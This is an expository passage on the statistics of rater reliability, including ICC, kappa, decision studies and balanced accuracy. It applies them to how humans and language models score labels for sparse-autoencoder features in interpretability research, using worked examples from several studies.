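Once researchers have these variances, they can predict the reliability of designs that they have not tried, in what the theory calls a decision study. Each source of error shrinks with the number of times the design samples it:

reliability for ranking = essay variance ÷ (essay variance + interaction variance ÷ raters + repetition variance ÷ total scorings per essay)

Strictness is missing from this formula because it does not affect the ranking if the same raters score all the essays. It does matter for a pass mark. In that case the rater variance, divided by the number of raters, belongs in the denominator too, and the result is called dependability. Sunkavalli's variances give these values:

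| Design | Reliability for ranking | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one scoring | .72 | .60 |
| One model, ten scorings | .79 | .65 |
| Three models, one scoring each | .89 | .82 |

Ten scorings by one model cost more than three times as much as one scoring by each of three models (if their prices are similar), but improve the result far less because they reduce only the repetition error, which was already small. Sunkavalli concludes that repetition makes a biased score more stable but not more accurate. The same logic applies to other facets. Suppose that several model judges compare two AI systems, and some favour one system's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding judges, not test questions, is the only way to reduce this error.

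The results were much worse in Lin's study, where the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in depression scores and stable differences between participants explained only 10.5%. Dependability was .11 for a single model with one prompt wording and answer format. Averaging over 11 models, five wordings and three formats raised it only to .53.

These figures apply to the raters and items in the study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies whatever will vary in actual use, but warns that its recommendations depend on which prompts and judges the pilot includes. The method also cannot detect errors that stay the same across raters and occasions. If all the raters score long essays too high, for example, the analysis counts the effect as a real difference between essays.

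### One rater or an average of several

Averaging several raters' scores raises the intraclass correlation (ICC), as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Han and colleagues had three people rate each interpretation. The ICCs were between .49 and .55 for a single rater and between .74 and .78 for the three-rater averages, which they used in their analysis.

The increase reflects a real reduction in random error. But a researcher whose raters miss a cutoff of .80 can pass it just by adding raters, which does not reduce any error the raters share. Suppose that 30% of the variance in one rater's scores comes from the quality of the essays, 20% from a liking for long essays that all the raters share, and 50% from errors unique to that rater. Two raters' scores will correlate at .50, because quality and length affect both raters' scores in the same way.

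| Raters averaged | ICC of the average | Share of variance from quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | .30 |
| 2 | .67 | .40 |
| 3 | .75 | .45 |
| 4 | .80 | .48 |
| 9 | .90 | .54 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .60 |

With four raters, the ICC of the average score reaches the cutoff, although less than half of the average's variance comes from quality. With an unlimited number of raters, the ICC is perfect, but the shared liking for long essays still accounts for 40% of the variance. Averaging does improve on one rater's scores, since the share of variance from quality doubles between one rater and an unlimited number. But the researcher can't tell from the ICC where that share will stop rising without raters who don't share the liking, or essays of known quality.

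Hayes and Krippendorff object to using Cronbach's alpha, with raters in place of test items, to measure whether raters agree, because it ignores differences in how strict the raters are. They accept it as a measure of how reliable the raters' average is. Some versions of the ICC also ignore these differences. A researcher using a pass mark needs a version that counts them as error.

### Disagreement as information

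Baden and colleagues argue that some disagreement comes from the texts themselves, whereas all these methods treat it as a fault in the ratings. During the 2020 American election campaign, the columnist Thomas Friedman tweeted "Trump's going to get re-elected, isn't he?" Coders who had to record the prediction could reasonably choose a Trump victory, or decide that the question at the end cast doubt on it. In other cases the meaning is clear but fits the categories in two ways. For example, the politician Stacey Abrams wrote that Trump "will likely not win", which a coder can record as a likely defeat or an unlikely victory.

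Baden and colleagues call this valid disagreement and distinguish it from error by whether it recurs. New coders would disagree about the same texts in much the same way, but they would make random mistakes on different texts each time. Baden and colleagues propose having many coders judge the same texts, estimating how much of the disagreement depends on the text, and not counting that part against the data. Good studies of ambiguous material could then meet the conventional thresholds, or researchers could explain why they did not.

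Forcing coders to agree can make data worse. If they count only explicit statements, they will agree more but miss everything that writers chose to hint at. It is hard to prove that a particular disagreement is valid, though, because coders may also split predictably over a text when the instructions are confusing. Abercrombie and colleagues expected workers to keep their answers on subjective texts and change them on ambiguous ones. They had two researchers sort the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but the two hardly agreed on some of the tasks, and the categories did not explain how consistent the workers had been. If researchers could declare disagreement valid after seeing a low coefficient, they would have another way to get past a cutoff.

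A practical objection is that many uses require one answer. A clinic either offers someone a further assessment or does not, and an auditor either relies on a feature label or looks for a better one. Baden and colleagues had to settle such cases in their own project, so they made a rule that a negation like the one in Abrams's tweet applies to the probability, and coders record an unlikely victory. They acknowledge that such rules make coders record the same prediction differently when its wording changes slightly.

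The disagreement can still be useful before anyone makes the decision. Artstein (2017) recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, not only to pass or fail an annotation scheme. Disagreement can also show which cases need a closer look. Lin tried accepting the majority verdict on depression only if at least 80% of the raters agreed, after correcting for strictness. This covered 71% of the participants, and the majority was right about 86% of them, compared with 78% of all participants. But the rule set aside 21 of the 45 people whose questionnaires indicated depression, and only 22 of the 104 others. The raters disagreed more often about the people the screening was meant to find, and someone would still have to decide the cases that were set aside.

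## How people and models score feature labels

People who score feature labels can often check their judgments against correct answers, which coders of newspaper articles can seldom do. Researchers can record how active a feature was on every token, so if a scorer uses a label to predict that the feature will be active in a certain passage, the record shows whether the prediction was right.

A label used this way resembles a one-line coding instruction, but a researcher can test it with a single scorer by counting correct predictions. In Krippendorff's terms, this measures accuracy, or agreement with a trusted standard, rather than replicability. Two scorers can agree about every passage and still be wrong about most of them.

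This answer key shows whether a feature was active on the word "omitted", but not whether "missing" is a vague label for that feature or a good one. Raters who judge labels on a scale from vague to good have no key, so researchers can only check whether the raters agree with each other. Even with a key, a wrong prediction may mean that the label is poor or that the scorer misread a good one.

### Rubric ratings

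In 2023, a team at Anthropic had one of its members rate features from a very small language model, mixed with neurons, the network's own units, without knowing which were which. The annotator looked at passages from across the range of activation and at the words that the feature or neuron made the model more likely to produce next. After forming an interpretation, the annotator gave points for four things:

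- confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3);
- how well the most active tokens fitted it (0 to 5);
- how well the promoted words fitted it (0 to 3, with an extra point if the words that didn't fit had clearly weaker effects);
- how specific it was (0 to 3).

The maximum is 14, because the extra point does not apply when all the promoted words fit. The annotator rated 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the annotator often could not form any interpretation of a neuron. These ratings have no chance level, because nobody can calculate what scores an annotator would give by guessing. With only one annotator, there is also no measure of agreement.

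Google DeepMind used more raters in 2024 to compare SAE designs. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) had five raters judge 150 features in one study and seven raters judge 192 in another. The raters did not know which design a feature came from, and the paper concludes that the two designs were comparably interpretable. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Varma and colleagues (2024) ran a manual study and an automated study of a later design. These studies compared groups of features, which takes less precision than judging a single feature.

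Paulo and colleagues had people rate the labels themselves. Raters saw a label and a passage in which the feature was active, then chose one of four descriptions, from 1 (the label is unrelated to the text) to 4 (the label describes the activation of the tokens). A label's score was its average rating over at least five passages. The study covered 81 labels and 700 passages.

In *SFAL* (Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025), four experts gave 100 labels separate ratings from 1 to 4 for soundness and completeness. Soundness is whether the label is true of the feature, and completeness is whether it covers all or most of the important activations. For the absence feature described at the start, the label "missing" would score well on soundness but lower on completeness, because it leaves out phrases such as "citation omitted". The experts saw only the passages that activated each feature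 most strongly, so they could not judge how well a label covered passages that activated the feature less strongly.

Language models can apply rubrics too. In 2024 Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a feature's interpretation fitted a passage, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies the active words). The model rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The strongest activations nearly all fitted the interpretations, and weaker ones fitted less well. Because the model rated only passages in which the feature was active, the ratings could show that the bridge was present when its feature was active, but could not reveal passages about the bridge in which the feature was inactive.

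### Simulation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced the first widely used method that scores labels against known answers. The paper applied the method to neurons, and other researchers later used it for SAE features. GPT-4, as the explainer, reads passages with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a label. As the scorer, GPT-4 then receives the label and new passages without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

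Suppose a feature is active on "eleven thousand" in the phrase "about eleven thousand people marched yesterday", and that the scorer makes predictions from two different labels:

| | about | eleven | thousand | people | marched | yesterday | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "large numbers" | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .95 |
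| Predicted from "crowds and quantities" | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | .49 |

The first label scores well even though none of the non-zero predictions is exactly right, because correlation ignores the level and scale of the predictions. The second label is too broad and loses points on "about" and "people". A real test uses many more tokens. Predictions unrelated to the activations would have a correlation of 0 on average. If the scorer predicts the same value for every token, the correlation is undefined, and the Anthropic team counted such cases as 0 in its version of the test.

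A label's score depends heavily on which passages are used to test it. Bills and colleagues mixed random passages with those that activated the neuron most strongly. An SAE feature is inactive in nearly all random text, so with this mix the scorer mostly has to tell strong activations from zero. The Anthropic team therefore drew half of its passages from across the full range of activations. It also replaced the Pearson correlation with a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations.

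Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that it would cost $18,700 per 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature. A shortcut that reads all the predictions at once reduced the estimate to $3,600, but it requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which the companies behind the leading closed models did not provide.

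*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) applies the same idea to vision models, using crowd workers to mark whether the concept named in a label is present in an input. The score is the correlation between their marks and the neuron's activations. Correlation suits this purpose because it penalizes a label both for inputs it wrongly covers and for inputs it misses. It also allows yes-or-no marks to be compared with the full range of activation values.

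### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues simplified the scorer's task to yes-or-no questions. They reasoned that an SAE feature is inactive almost everywhere, so a label that can be used to predict when the feature is active captures most of its behaviour. In detection, the scorer reads a label and five short passages in random order, then answers 1 for each passage in which it predicts the feature is active and 0 for the others. It does not have to identify which word activates the feature.

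The score is best calculated as balanced accuracy, which gives the active and inactive passages equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of active passages identified + share of inactive passages identified) ÷ 2

Here is an invented example with ten passages and the label "words for something missing":

| Passage | Recorded | Scorer's prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the last two pages were missing" | Active | Active | Yes |
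| "her name was absent from the list" | Active | Active | Yes |
| "a lack of clean water" | Active | Active | Yes |
| "Smith v. Jones (citation omitted)" | Active | Inactive | No |
| "we missed the last train home" | Inactive | Active | No |
| "add two eggs and stir" | Inactive | Inactive | Yes |
| "the tower opened in 1889" | Inactive | Inactive | Yes |
| "soup, bread and a little cheese" | Inactive | Inactive | Yes |
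| "the committee meets on Tuesdays" | Inactive | Inactive | Yes |
| "her brother plays the cello" | Inactive | Inactive | Yes |

The scorer identified three of the four active passages and five of the six inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is (.75 + .83) ÷ 2, or .79. A scorer that always answered "inactive" would be right about six of the ten passages, but its balanced accuracy would be (0 + 1) ÷ 2, or .50, the same as for guessing. If the label had mentioned omissions, the scorer would probably have recognized the legal citation, raising the score to .92.

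Real tests use more passages, so that one prediction changes the score less. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive passages of 32 tokens each. They divided the feature's activations into ten groups by strength and took ten passages from each, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The key depends on the chosen threshold for "active", which here is any activation above zero, although the Anthropic researchers expected very weak activations to mean little.

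Paulo and colleagues also scored labels they had assigned to features at random. The median detection score was .51, but a quarter of these labels scored .58 or more. Guessing by coin toss on 200 passages would give a score above .52 only about a quarter of the time. The random labels' scores vary more than that, presumably because some labels happen to fit the active passages better or worse than the inactive ones. Real labels had a median score of .74, and the middle half scored between .63 and .85.

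Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the right tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the label. The marks are on the tokens that activated the feature in the correct cases, and on random tokens in the others. Chance is again .50.

A label can score well on one test and badly on another. One that began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored .90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognized the right kind of verb when it was marked. It scored only .43 on detection, because many passages contain such a verb and the label was little help in telling which ones activated the feature. A label for web addresses containing query parameters scored .97 on fuzzing, where the scorer could easily recognize a marked address, but .19 on simulation, where it could not predict which part of the address would activate the feature.

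Detection and fuzzing each cost less than $700 per 100,000 features in the same estimate, and both are still in use in 2026. Neuronpedia offers fuzzing scores based on 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 inactive passages with random tokens marked. Its scorer's word choice is partly random, so repeating a test can change the score. Kim and colleagues used both kinds of test in *DECODE*, and the yes-or-no predictions in the *C²R* study were also of this kind.

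Researchers also reuse delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released. The LessWrong post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* uses it in an experiment on labels for 40 features of Gemma 3 27B. The explainer sees the five passages that activate a feature most strongly, and the test uses the next ten. Because all fifteen passages come from the top of the feature's activation range, these scores are not comparable with scores from tests that cover the whole range.

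### Scores without a rater's verdict

Some methods get a score from a model without asking it for a judgment. In embedding scoring, a small language model turns the label and each passage into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The score is the probability that a random passage that activates the feature is more similar to the label than a random passage that doesn't, so a useless label scores .50. Paulo and colleagues estimate that embedding scoring costs about $50 per 100,000 features.

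Surprisal scoring tests whether a label helps a language model predict passages in which the feature is active. The researcher measures the probability that the model assigns to each passage after the label, and again after a placeholder, "Various unrelated sentences". The score is the probability that the label helps more with a random active passage than with a random inactive one. Like detection, surprisal scoring checks the label against whether the feature is active in each passage, but its scores correlated less well with people's ratings than detection or fuzzing scores did.

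Mercorio and colleagues score labels without testing them on passages. For each feature they make two lists of neighbours, one of features with similar labels and one of features that tend to be active in the same stretches of text. The more closely the lists match, the higher the score, up to 1. This took two hours on one graphics processor, whereas fuzzing scores for one of their models cost about $100 in fees. But features can be active together without meaning similar things, such as those for a verb and its object, so their labels could be accurate and still score badly. An accurate label can also lose points because the labels of neighbouring features are wrong.

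### Four measures in FADE

A single score does not show what is wrong with a label. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore calculate four.

For clarity, a language model writes passages that fit the label, and the researcher compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random text. If the label is right, the written passages should activate the feature more strongly:

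clarity = |2 × share of pairs in which the written passage has the higher activation − 1|

Clarity is measured on pairs of passages, each with one passage that a model wrote from the feature's label and one random passage. It is 1 if the written passage always has the higher activation and 0 if it does half the time. In one example, the feature responded to the idiom "under one's belt", but its label was just "belt". A model given that label will write about clothing, so clarity was low.

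Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural text. A model rates passages with various levels of activation as not expressing the concept in the label (0), partly expressing it (1) or clearly expressing it (2). Puri and colleagues discard the passages rated 1 and compare the activations of the other two groups. Purity uses the same ratings to test whether the strongest activations belong only to that concept. It is measured by average precision, which comes from research on search engines. The researcher ranks the passages from strongest activation to weakest. At each passage that contains the concept, they calculate what share of the passages so far contain it, and then they average these shares.

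Suppose five passages, ordered from highest to lowest activation, are rated 2, 2, 0, 2 and 0. There are six ways to pair a passage that contains the concept with one that doesn't, and the passage with the concept has the higher activation in five of them, so responsiveness is 2 × .83 − 1, or .67. At the three passages with the concept, the share of passages up to that point that contain it is 1, 1 and .75, so purity, the average of these shares, is .92. If the activations were unrelated to the concept, in a large sample responsiveness would be near 0, but purity would be near the share of all passages that contain the concept. Purity therefore depends on prevalence, as kappa does, and a purity of .60 is impressive only if far fewer than 60% of the passages contain the concept.

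These measures combine a rating model's judgments of passages with the feature's recorded activations. The activations are fixed, but there is no answer key for whether a passage "partly" expresses a concept. If the rating model misunderstands the label, it may classify the passages wrongly and give a good label a low score. A misunderstanding also lowers the score in detection.

The fourth measure, faithfulness, concerns what the feature does to the model's output. The researcher sets the feature to various strengths while the model continues a text, and another model judges whether the concept appears:

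faithfulness = (highest share of outputs with the concept − share with the feature off) ÷ (1 − share with the feature off)

If the concept appears in 10% of outputs with the feature off and in 55% at the most effective strength, faithfulness is (.55 − .10) ÷ (1 − .10), or .50. The formula uses the best result from several strengths and counts a decrease as zero, so a feature with no real effect tends to score slightly above 0 by chance.

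Paulo and colleagues proposed a related test, intervention scoring. It measures how much better a language model predicts the label after reading text produced with the feature turned up than after reading ordinary output. They compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make the output trivially easy to describe. This test can support labels that detection would reject. One feature made Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, but no simple description covered the passages in which it was active, and it scored only .60 on detection.

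### Intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose's intruder task tests whether a feature has a recognizable pattern, without using a label. A rater sees five passages and looks for the one that does not activate the feature. The other four have similar activation strengths, and the intruder activates some other feature. All five have marked tokens, chosen at random in the intruder, so the rater cannot identify it from the marks alone. The task has a correct answer, and guessing gives an accuracy of .20.

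People found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the four passages came from the strongest activations. A feature can score well even if nobody can put its pattern into words, which Paulo and Belrose regard as an advantage. An auditor can't use the score to check whether a feature's label is right, but it can help explain a low detection score. If raters find the intruder easily, the feature has a pattern, so the label is more likely to be the problem.

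For most features, a person saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages, so individual scores are rough. Someone guessing on ten sets will find at least three intruders, for a score of .30 or more, about one time in three.

### Label cutoffs and the reasons given for them

Researchers have set label cutoffs on several of these scales:

| Source | Cutoff | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | Simulation score of at least .8 for a well-explained neuron | The label accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity |
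| Anthropic team, 2023 | More than 8 of 14 rubric points for a "quite interpretable" feature | None beyond the team's own impression, which it called very subjective |
| Paulo and Belrose, 2025 | Intruder score above .20 for any interpretability | Guessing gives .20 |
| Paulo and Belrose, 2025 | Further steps at .40, .60 and .80 for higher degrees | None |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | .35 on the average of several scores | It screened out low scorers and split the features about evenly |

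The .8 cutoff has the most substantial justification. OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least .8. It says that, judging by GPT-4's predictions, these labels "account for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". The square of a correlation is the share of variance that the best straight-line prediction explains, so a correlation of .8 corresponds to 64% of the variance, which is most of it. But any correlation above .71 corresponds to more than half, so the same reasoning would support a cutoff of .75 as well as .8. It also doesn't show what a user could safely do with a label that reached either cutoff.

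A simulation score also applies only to the passages in the test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same GPT-4 labels more strictly, requiring a neuron to be active on all the texts that refer to the concept and on no others. Even the most confident labels had high error rates. Puri and colleagues compared a random sample of neurons from a Llama model with the tenth of the sample that had the highest simulation scores. The top tenth did only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. A high simulation score is therefore weak evidence that the label covers everything the neuron responds to strongly.

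The .20 cutoff for intruder detection has a clear statistical meaning, but it is only a lower limit. A feature at or below it shows no sign of a pattern the rater can recognize, and a feature slightly above it may have scored there by luck. For detection, the scores of random labels could serve as a similar lower limit. A cutoff of .58 would still accept a quarter of the random labels and reject fewer than a quarter of the real ones.

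The same number is harder to reach on some scales than on others. The formula that corrects agreement for chance can make detection and intruder scores comparable, with the guessing score as the chance level. A detection score of .80 becomes (.80 − .50) ÷ (1 − .50), or .60, and an intruder score of .80 becomes (.80 − .20) ÷ (1 − .20), or .75. In a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the corrected score is exactly Cohen's kappa between the scorer's predictions and the record. A kappa of .80 would require a detection score of .90, and at least three-quarters of the real labels scored lower than that.

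## How far label scores depend on the rater and the procedure

A feature label's score can change with the rater and with the passages used. Most studies compare raters on the same passages, usually to show that a model can replace human raters. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the same rater and varied the rest of the procedure. Their results suggest that the choice of passages affects scores more than the choice between good raters, although no study has yet varied both together.

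### People and models looking for the intruder

In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, people and models do exactly the same thing. Paulo and Belrose did the human ratings themselves, for 56 features of SmolLM2, a small language model. The person saw 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature and each of five models saw 100. The table gives the correlations between their scores:

| Rater | Correlation with the person | Correlations with the other larger models |
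|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | .84 | .87 to .91 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | .83 | .85 to .87 |
| QwQ 32B | .78 | .85 to .91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .77 | .85 to .89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .64 | .58 to .65 |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder only 27% of the time, when guessing would give 20%, so its scores contain little information about the features. The four larger models' scores correlate more closely with one another (.88 on average) than with the person's (.81). Shared tendencies among the models could explain this gap, but the person's scores are also noisier because they come from fewer passages. If the features' true accuracies have a standard deviation of .25, Spearman's correction for attenuation, which adjusts for this noise, nearly closes the gap by raising the two averages to about .90 and .88.

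Two people also rated a smaller set of 40 features, with three to five sets of passages for each feature. Their scores correlated at .87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at .86 with the first person's and .69 with the second's. Whether Claude seems as good as a second human rater therefore depends on which person it is compared with. With 40 features, the 95% confidence intervals for Claude's two correlations are wide, about .75 to .92 and .48 to .82, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

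The .87 is surprisingly high for so few passages. If each person had seen different passages, chance errors alone would have limited the correlation to about .60, again assuming a standard deviation of .25. One likely explanation is that they saw the same passages and found the same ones easy. In that case, the .87 shows that they agreed about those passages, but the features could still have ranked differently on new ones.

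Paulo and Belrose also sorted the features into five bins, each .20 wide, and compared the person's bins with Claude's. Binning hides small differences within a bin but counts small differences across an edge as disagreements. A feature with a true accuracy of .65 belongs in the bin from .60 to .80, but in a test with 15 sets of passages it will land in another bin at least three times in ten.

Studies with crowd workers must also choose how to combine marks from many people who each judge a little. *Beyond Top Activations*, the study of vision models, uses Bayesian aggregation. Suppose that a concept is present in 2% of images and that each worker is right 90% of the time. After one worker marks the concept as present, the probability that it is present is only 16%. It rises to 62% after two such marks and 94% after three. This calculation assumes that the workers make mistakes independently.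 If an ambiguous label misled all three, the researcher would be nearly certain of a wrong answer.

### Matching predictions and correlated scores

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with three human annotators and found an average match rate of 97.3% and an average correlation of .74. The individual annotators matched the model on 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of predictions, but their feature scores correlated with the model's at .74, .63 and .86.

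Some arithmetic shows how both results can hold. A match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 mismatches among an annotator's 450 predictions (15 for each of 30 features), and each mismatch changes one feature's score by one fifteenth, or .067. When two sets of scores have the same variance, their correlation depends on the size of the differences between them:

correlation = 1 − variance of the differences ÷ (2 × variance of the scores)

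Suppose the 12 mismatches fall on 12 different features, half in each direction. The variance of the differences, counted in predictions, is then 12 ÷ 30, or .40. The correlation will be .74 if the scores have a standard deviation of about .9 of a prediction, which is .06 on the scale from 0 to 1. A standard deviation that small is plausible because the average scores in the study were around .9, which left little room for variation. With a standard deviation of .20, the same 12 mismatches would have given a correlation of .98.

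One answer being much more common does not fully explain the high match rate. In the example test that Jin and colleagues print, six of the 15 passages contain the word the label describes, "round" or "circular". If other tests had a similar mix, chance agreement would be about .52 and kappa about .94. The same judgments would then pass a cutoff of .80 on kappa but fail it on the correlation. Kappa is the better guide to whether the model predicts what people would predict, and the correlation is the better guide to whether the model and people would pick the same features as the best described.

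The annotators also wrote their own labels before making predictions, so a mismatch could come from a different label as well as a different judgment. Replacing GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5 tests the scorer more directly. Within each of five SAE designs, the two models' scores correlated at .81 to .94. Their average scores for each design differed by less than .01, and they ranked the five designs in the same order. But both models come from OpenAI, so they may share tendencies that a model from another company would not.

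### Ratings near a pass mark

Agreement is harder to judge when raters use a rubric. The two researchers in Liu and colleagues' study rated the plausibility of the 40 descriptions connecting a feature's input to its output, and their weighted kappa was .841. This version of kappa treats a two-point disagreement as four times as serious as a one-point one, so near misses lower it only slightly. The researchers gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 37 of the 40 descriptions, for an ordinary kappa of .826.

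They also sorted the features into three types, according to whether the output expressed the same concept as the input, a related concept, or one with no supported connection. They agreed on 28 of 40, and kappa was .576. Liu and colleagues say that the researchers "agree strongly" on plausibility and call their agreement on types "substantial". On Landis and Koch's scale, .576 is "moderate", and it is too low for tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. With 40 features, the 95% interval runs from roughly .38 to .78, so the sample is too small to settle which description fits. Liu and colleagues used the same three types to report that 63.7% of 215 features promote a concept related to, but different from, the one that activates them. A model classified those features and the researchers reviewed its work, but a kappa of .576 suggests that other reviewers might have reached a noticeably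 different percentage.

The 40 features were a stratified sample, chosen to include low, middle and high scores. That spread makes the features easier to rank and tends to raise the coefficients. The system's scores had rank correlations of .81 and .78 with the two researchers' ratings. On all 250 features in the study, scores from two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol, had a rank correlation of .65, and the models gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 80.4% of the descriptions. Because the two comparisons used different mixes of features, they do not show whether the models agree better with people than with each other.

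We should also expect the two models to disagree because DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote, revised and scored the descriptions, and the system stopped revising once everything had passed. Some descriptions will have passed only because DeepSeek-V4-Pro happened to give them high scores, and GPT-5.6-Sol would tend to score those lower. Stopping at the pass mark also leaves many scores at or just above it. In the final results, 80.0% of features met every requirement. That figure stays the same if the pass mark for the connection drops from 4 to 3, but falls to 16.4% if the pass mark rises to 5. The 16.4% probably understates what the system could do with a pass mark of 5, since it would have kept revising for longer.

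### The mix of passages in the test

The proportion of active passages in a test can greatly change some scores. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives an example from a related problem. Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Lasy and colleagues wrote short explanations of which tokens go to which expert, then had a model use the explanations to make predictions, much as in detection.

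Lasy and colleagues measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of "active" predictions that are right) and recall (the share of active passages found). A rival method's reported F1 scores were above .8 for most sub-networks in its original tests. When Lasy and colleagues tested it, its average F1 was .38 on one model and .31 on another. Half the passages in the original tests were active, compared with 15% in theirs. Always answering "active" gets an F1 of .67 on the original tests and .26 on theirs.

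A scorer that does use the explanation also loses F1 points when fewer passages are active. Suppose it recognizes 80% of active passages and correctly rejects 80% of inactive ones. Its F1 is .80 when half the passages are active, but .55 when 15% are, because most of its "active" predictions are wrong. Its balanced accuracy is .80 on both tests. The mix of passages therefore explains much of the drop in F1, but probably not all. The original test also used only passages from the top of the activation range, and its scorer accepted a rough fit, while Lasy and colleagues' scorer required a match in context. A cutoff for F1 would have to specify all of these choices.

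### Changing everything except the scorer

van der Ben and colleagues studied features of two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 features per experiment. They scored the labels on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, with Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout. Each experiment changed one part of the procedure:

- **Body of text:** general web text from two collections (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia, or computer code.
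- **Random draw:** five draws of ten passages each, from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** the original label and three paraphrases with the same meaning.

A new body of text or a new draw of passages could also change the label, because the explainer wrote another label from the new passages. One Pythia feature got a label about species of bacteria from the Pile passages and a label about computer viruses from the code passages. In the wording experiment, the passages stayed the same and only the label's wording changed.

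The table gives the intraclass correlations (ICCs):

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | Pythia | .03 | .15 | .08 | .12 |
| Body of text | Apertus | .16 | .41 | .02 | .11 |
| Random draw | Pythia | −.02 | .18 | .35 | −.01 |
| Random draw | Apertus | −.05 | .07 | .16 | −.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | .57 | .75 | .30 | .48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | .44 | .85 | .13 | .29 |
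| Wording | Pythia | .86 | .82 | .24 | .65 |
| Wording | Apertus | .93 | .93 | .27 | .85 |

Every test except fuzzing gives fairly stable scores when only the wording changes and very unstable scores when the passages change. Specialized features could explain some of the low values for different bodies of text. But the Pile and C4 are both general web text, and the ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile still overlapped with the top ten on C4 less than chance would predict.

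Fuzzing has low ICCs in every row, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. But the average fuzzing score was about .55 on Pythia and .52 on Apertus, and guessing gives .50. When nearly every label scores close to guessing, any procedure has few real differences to reproduce. A version of fuzzing on which good labels score .90 might well be more reliable.

### Noise or a narrow spread

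A low ICC can mean that the errors are large or that the features are too alike, as with the teacher who marked only the essays of finalists. The published standard deviations make it possible to tell the two apart, because together with the ICCs they give the standard error of measurement, or typical error. These are the results for Apertus:

| Test | What changed | Standard deviation of scores | ICC | Typical error |
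|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Wording | .16 | .93 | .04 |
| Detection | Explainer | .05 | .85 | .02 |
| Detection | Random draw | .05 | .07 | .05 |
| Simulation | Wording | .45 | .93 | .12 |
| Simulation | Explainer | .21 | .44 | .16 |
| Simulation | Random draw | .34 | −.05 | .35 |

For detection, the ICC was .07 for new draws and .93 for new wordings, even though new draws produced only slightly larger errors. Most of the difference in ICC comes from the spread of the scores, which was three times as wide in the wording experiment. If the features in the draw experiment had varied that much and the errors had stayed the same size, the ICC for new draws would have been about .91. The .07 is clearly not a fixed property of detection, although .91 is a rough figure because the errors might have grown too.

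Detection used only ten active and ten inactive passages, so one changed answer could move a score by .05. The standard deviation of the scores in the draw experiment was also .05, so two typical labels differed by about one answer, which helps explain why new passages changed their order. The ICC was .85 when the explainer changed, even though the scores had the same narrow spread, but that experiment kept the same passages. A label that happened to get easy passages kept that advantage, and the ICC counted the luck as a real difference between features.

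For simulation, by contrast, a new draw produced errors about three times as large as a new wording did, so the low ICC reflects real noise. The pattern is the same in Pythia for both tests.

Much of the noise in simulation affected nearly all the features together. The average scores in the five draws were .21, .27, .52, .08 and −.12 on Pythia, and .15, .21, .46, .09 and −.13 on Apertus, so the draws ranked in the same order on both models. If the noise had been independent across features, averages over 150 or more features would typically have moved by only about .02. Something about each draw must have raised or lowered scores generally on both models.

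These shifts also explain the negative ICCs. The version of the ICC used for draws counts a general shift in scores as error, even though it leaves the ranking unchanged. Removing the shifts, using the published averages and standard deviations, gives ICCs of roughly .12 for Pythia and .04 for Apertus. Contrary to van der Ben and colleagues' interpretation of the negative values, the rankings were not less consistent than chance, though they were still very unstable.

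A shift this large would invalidate a comparison between papers that used different draws. The largest gap between two SAE designs in average simulation score on Pythia was .15, while two draws for a single design differed by as much as .65. Within one paper, using the same draw for every design should remove most of the shift.

### Does the scorer repeat itself?

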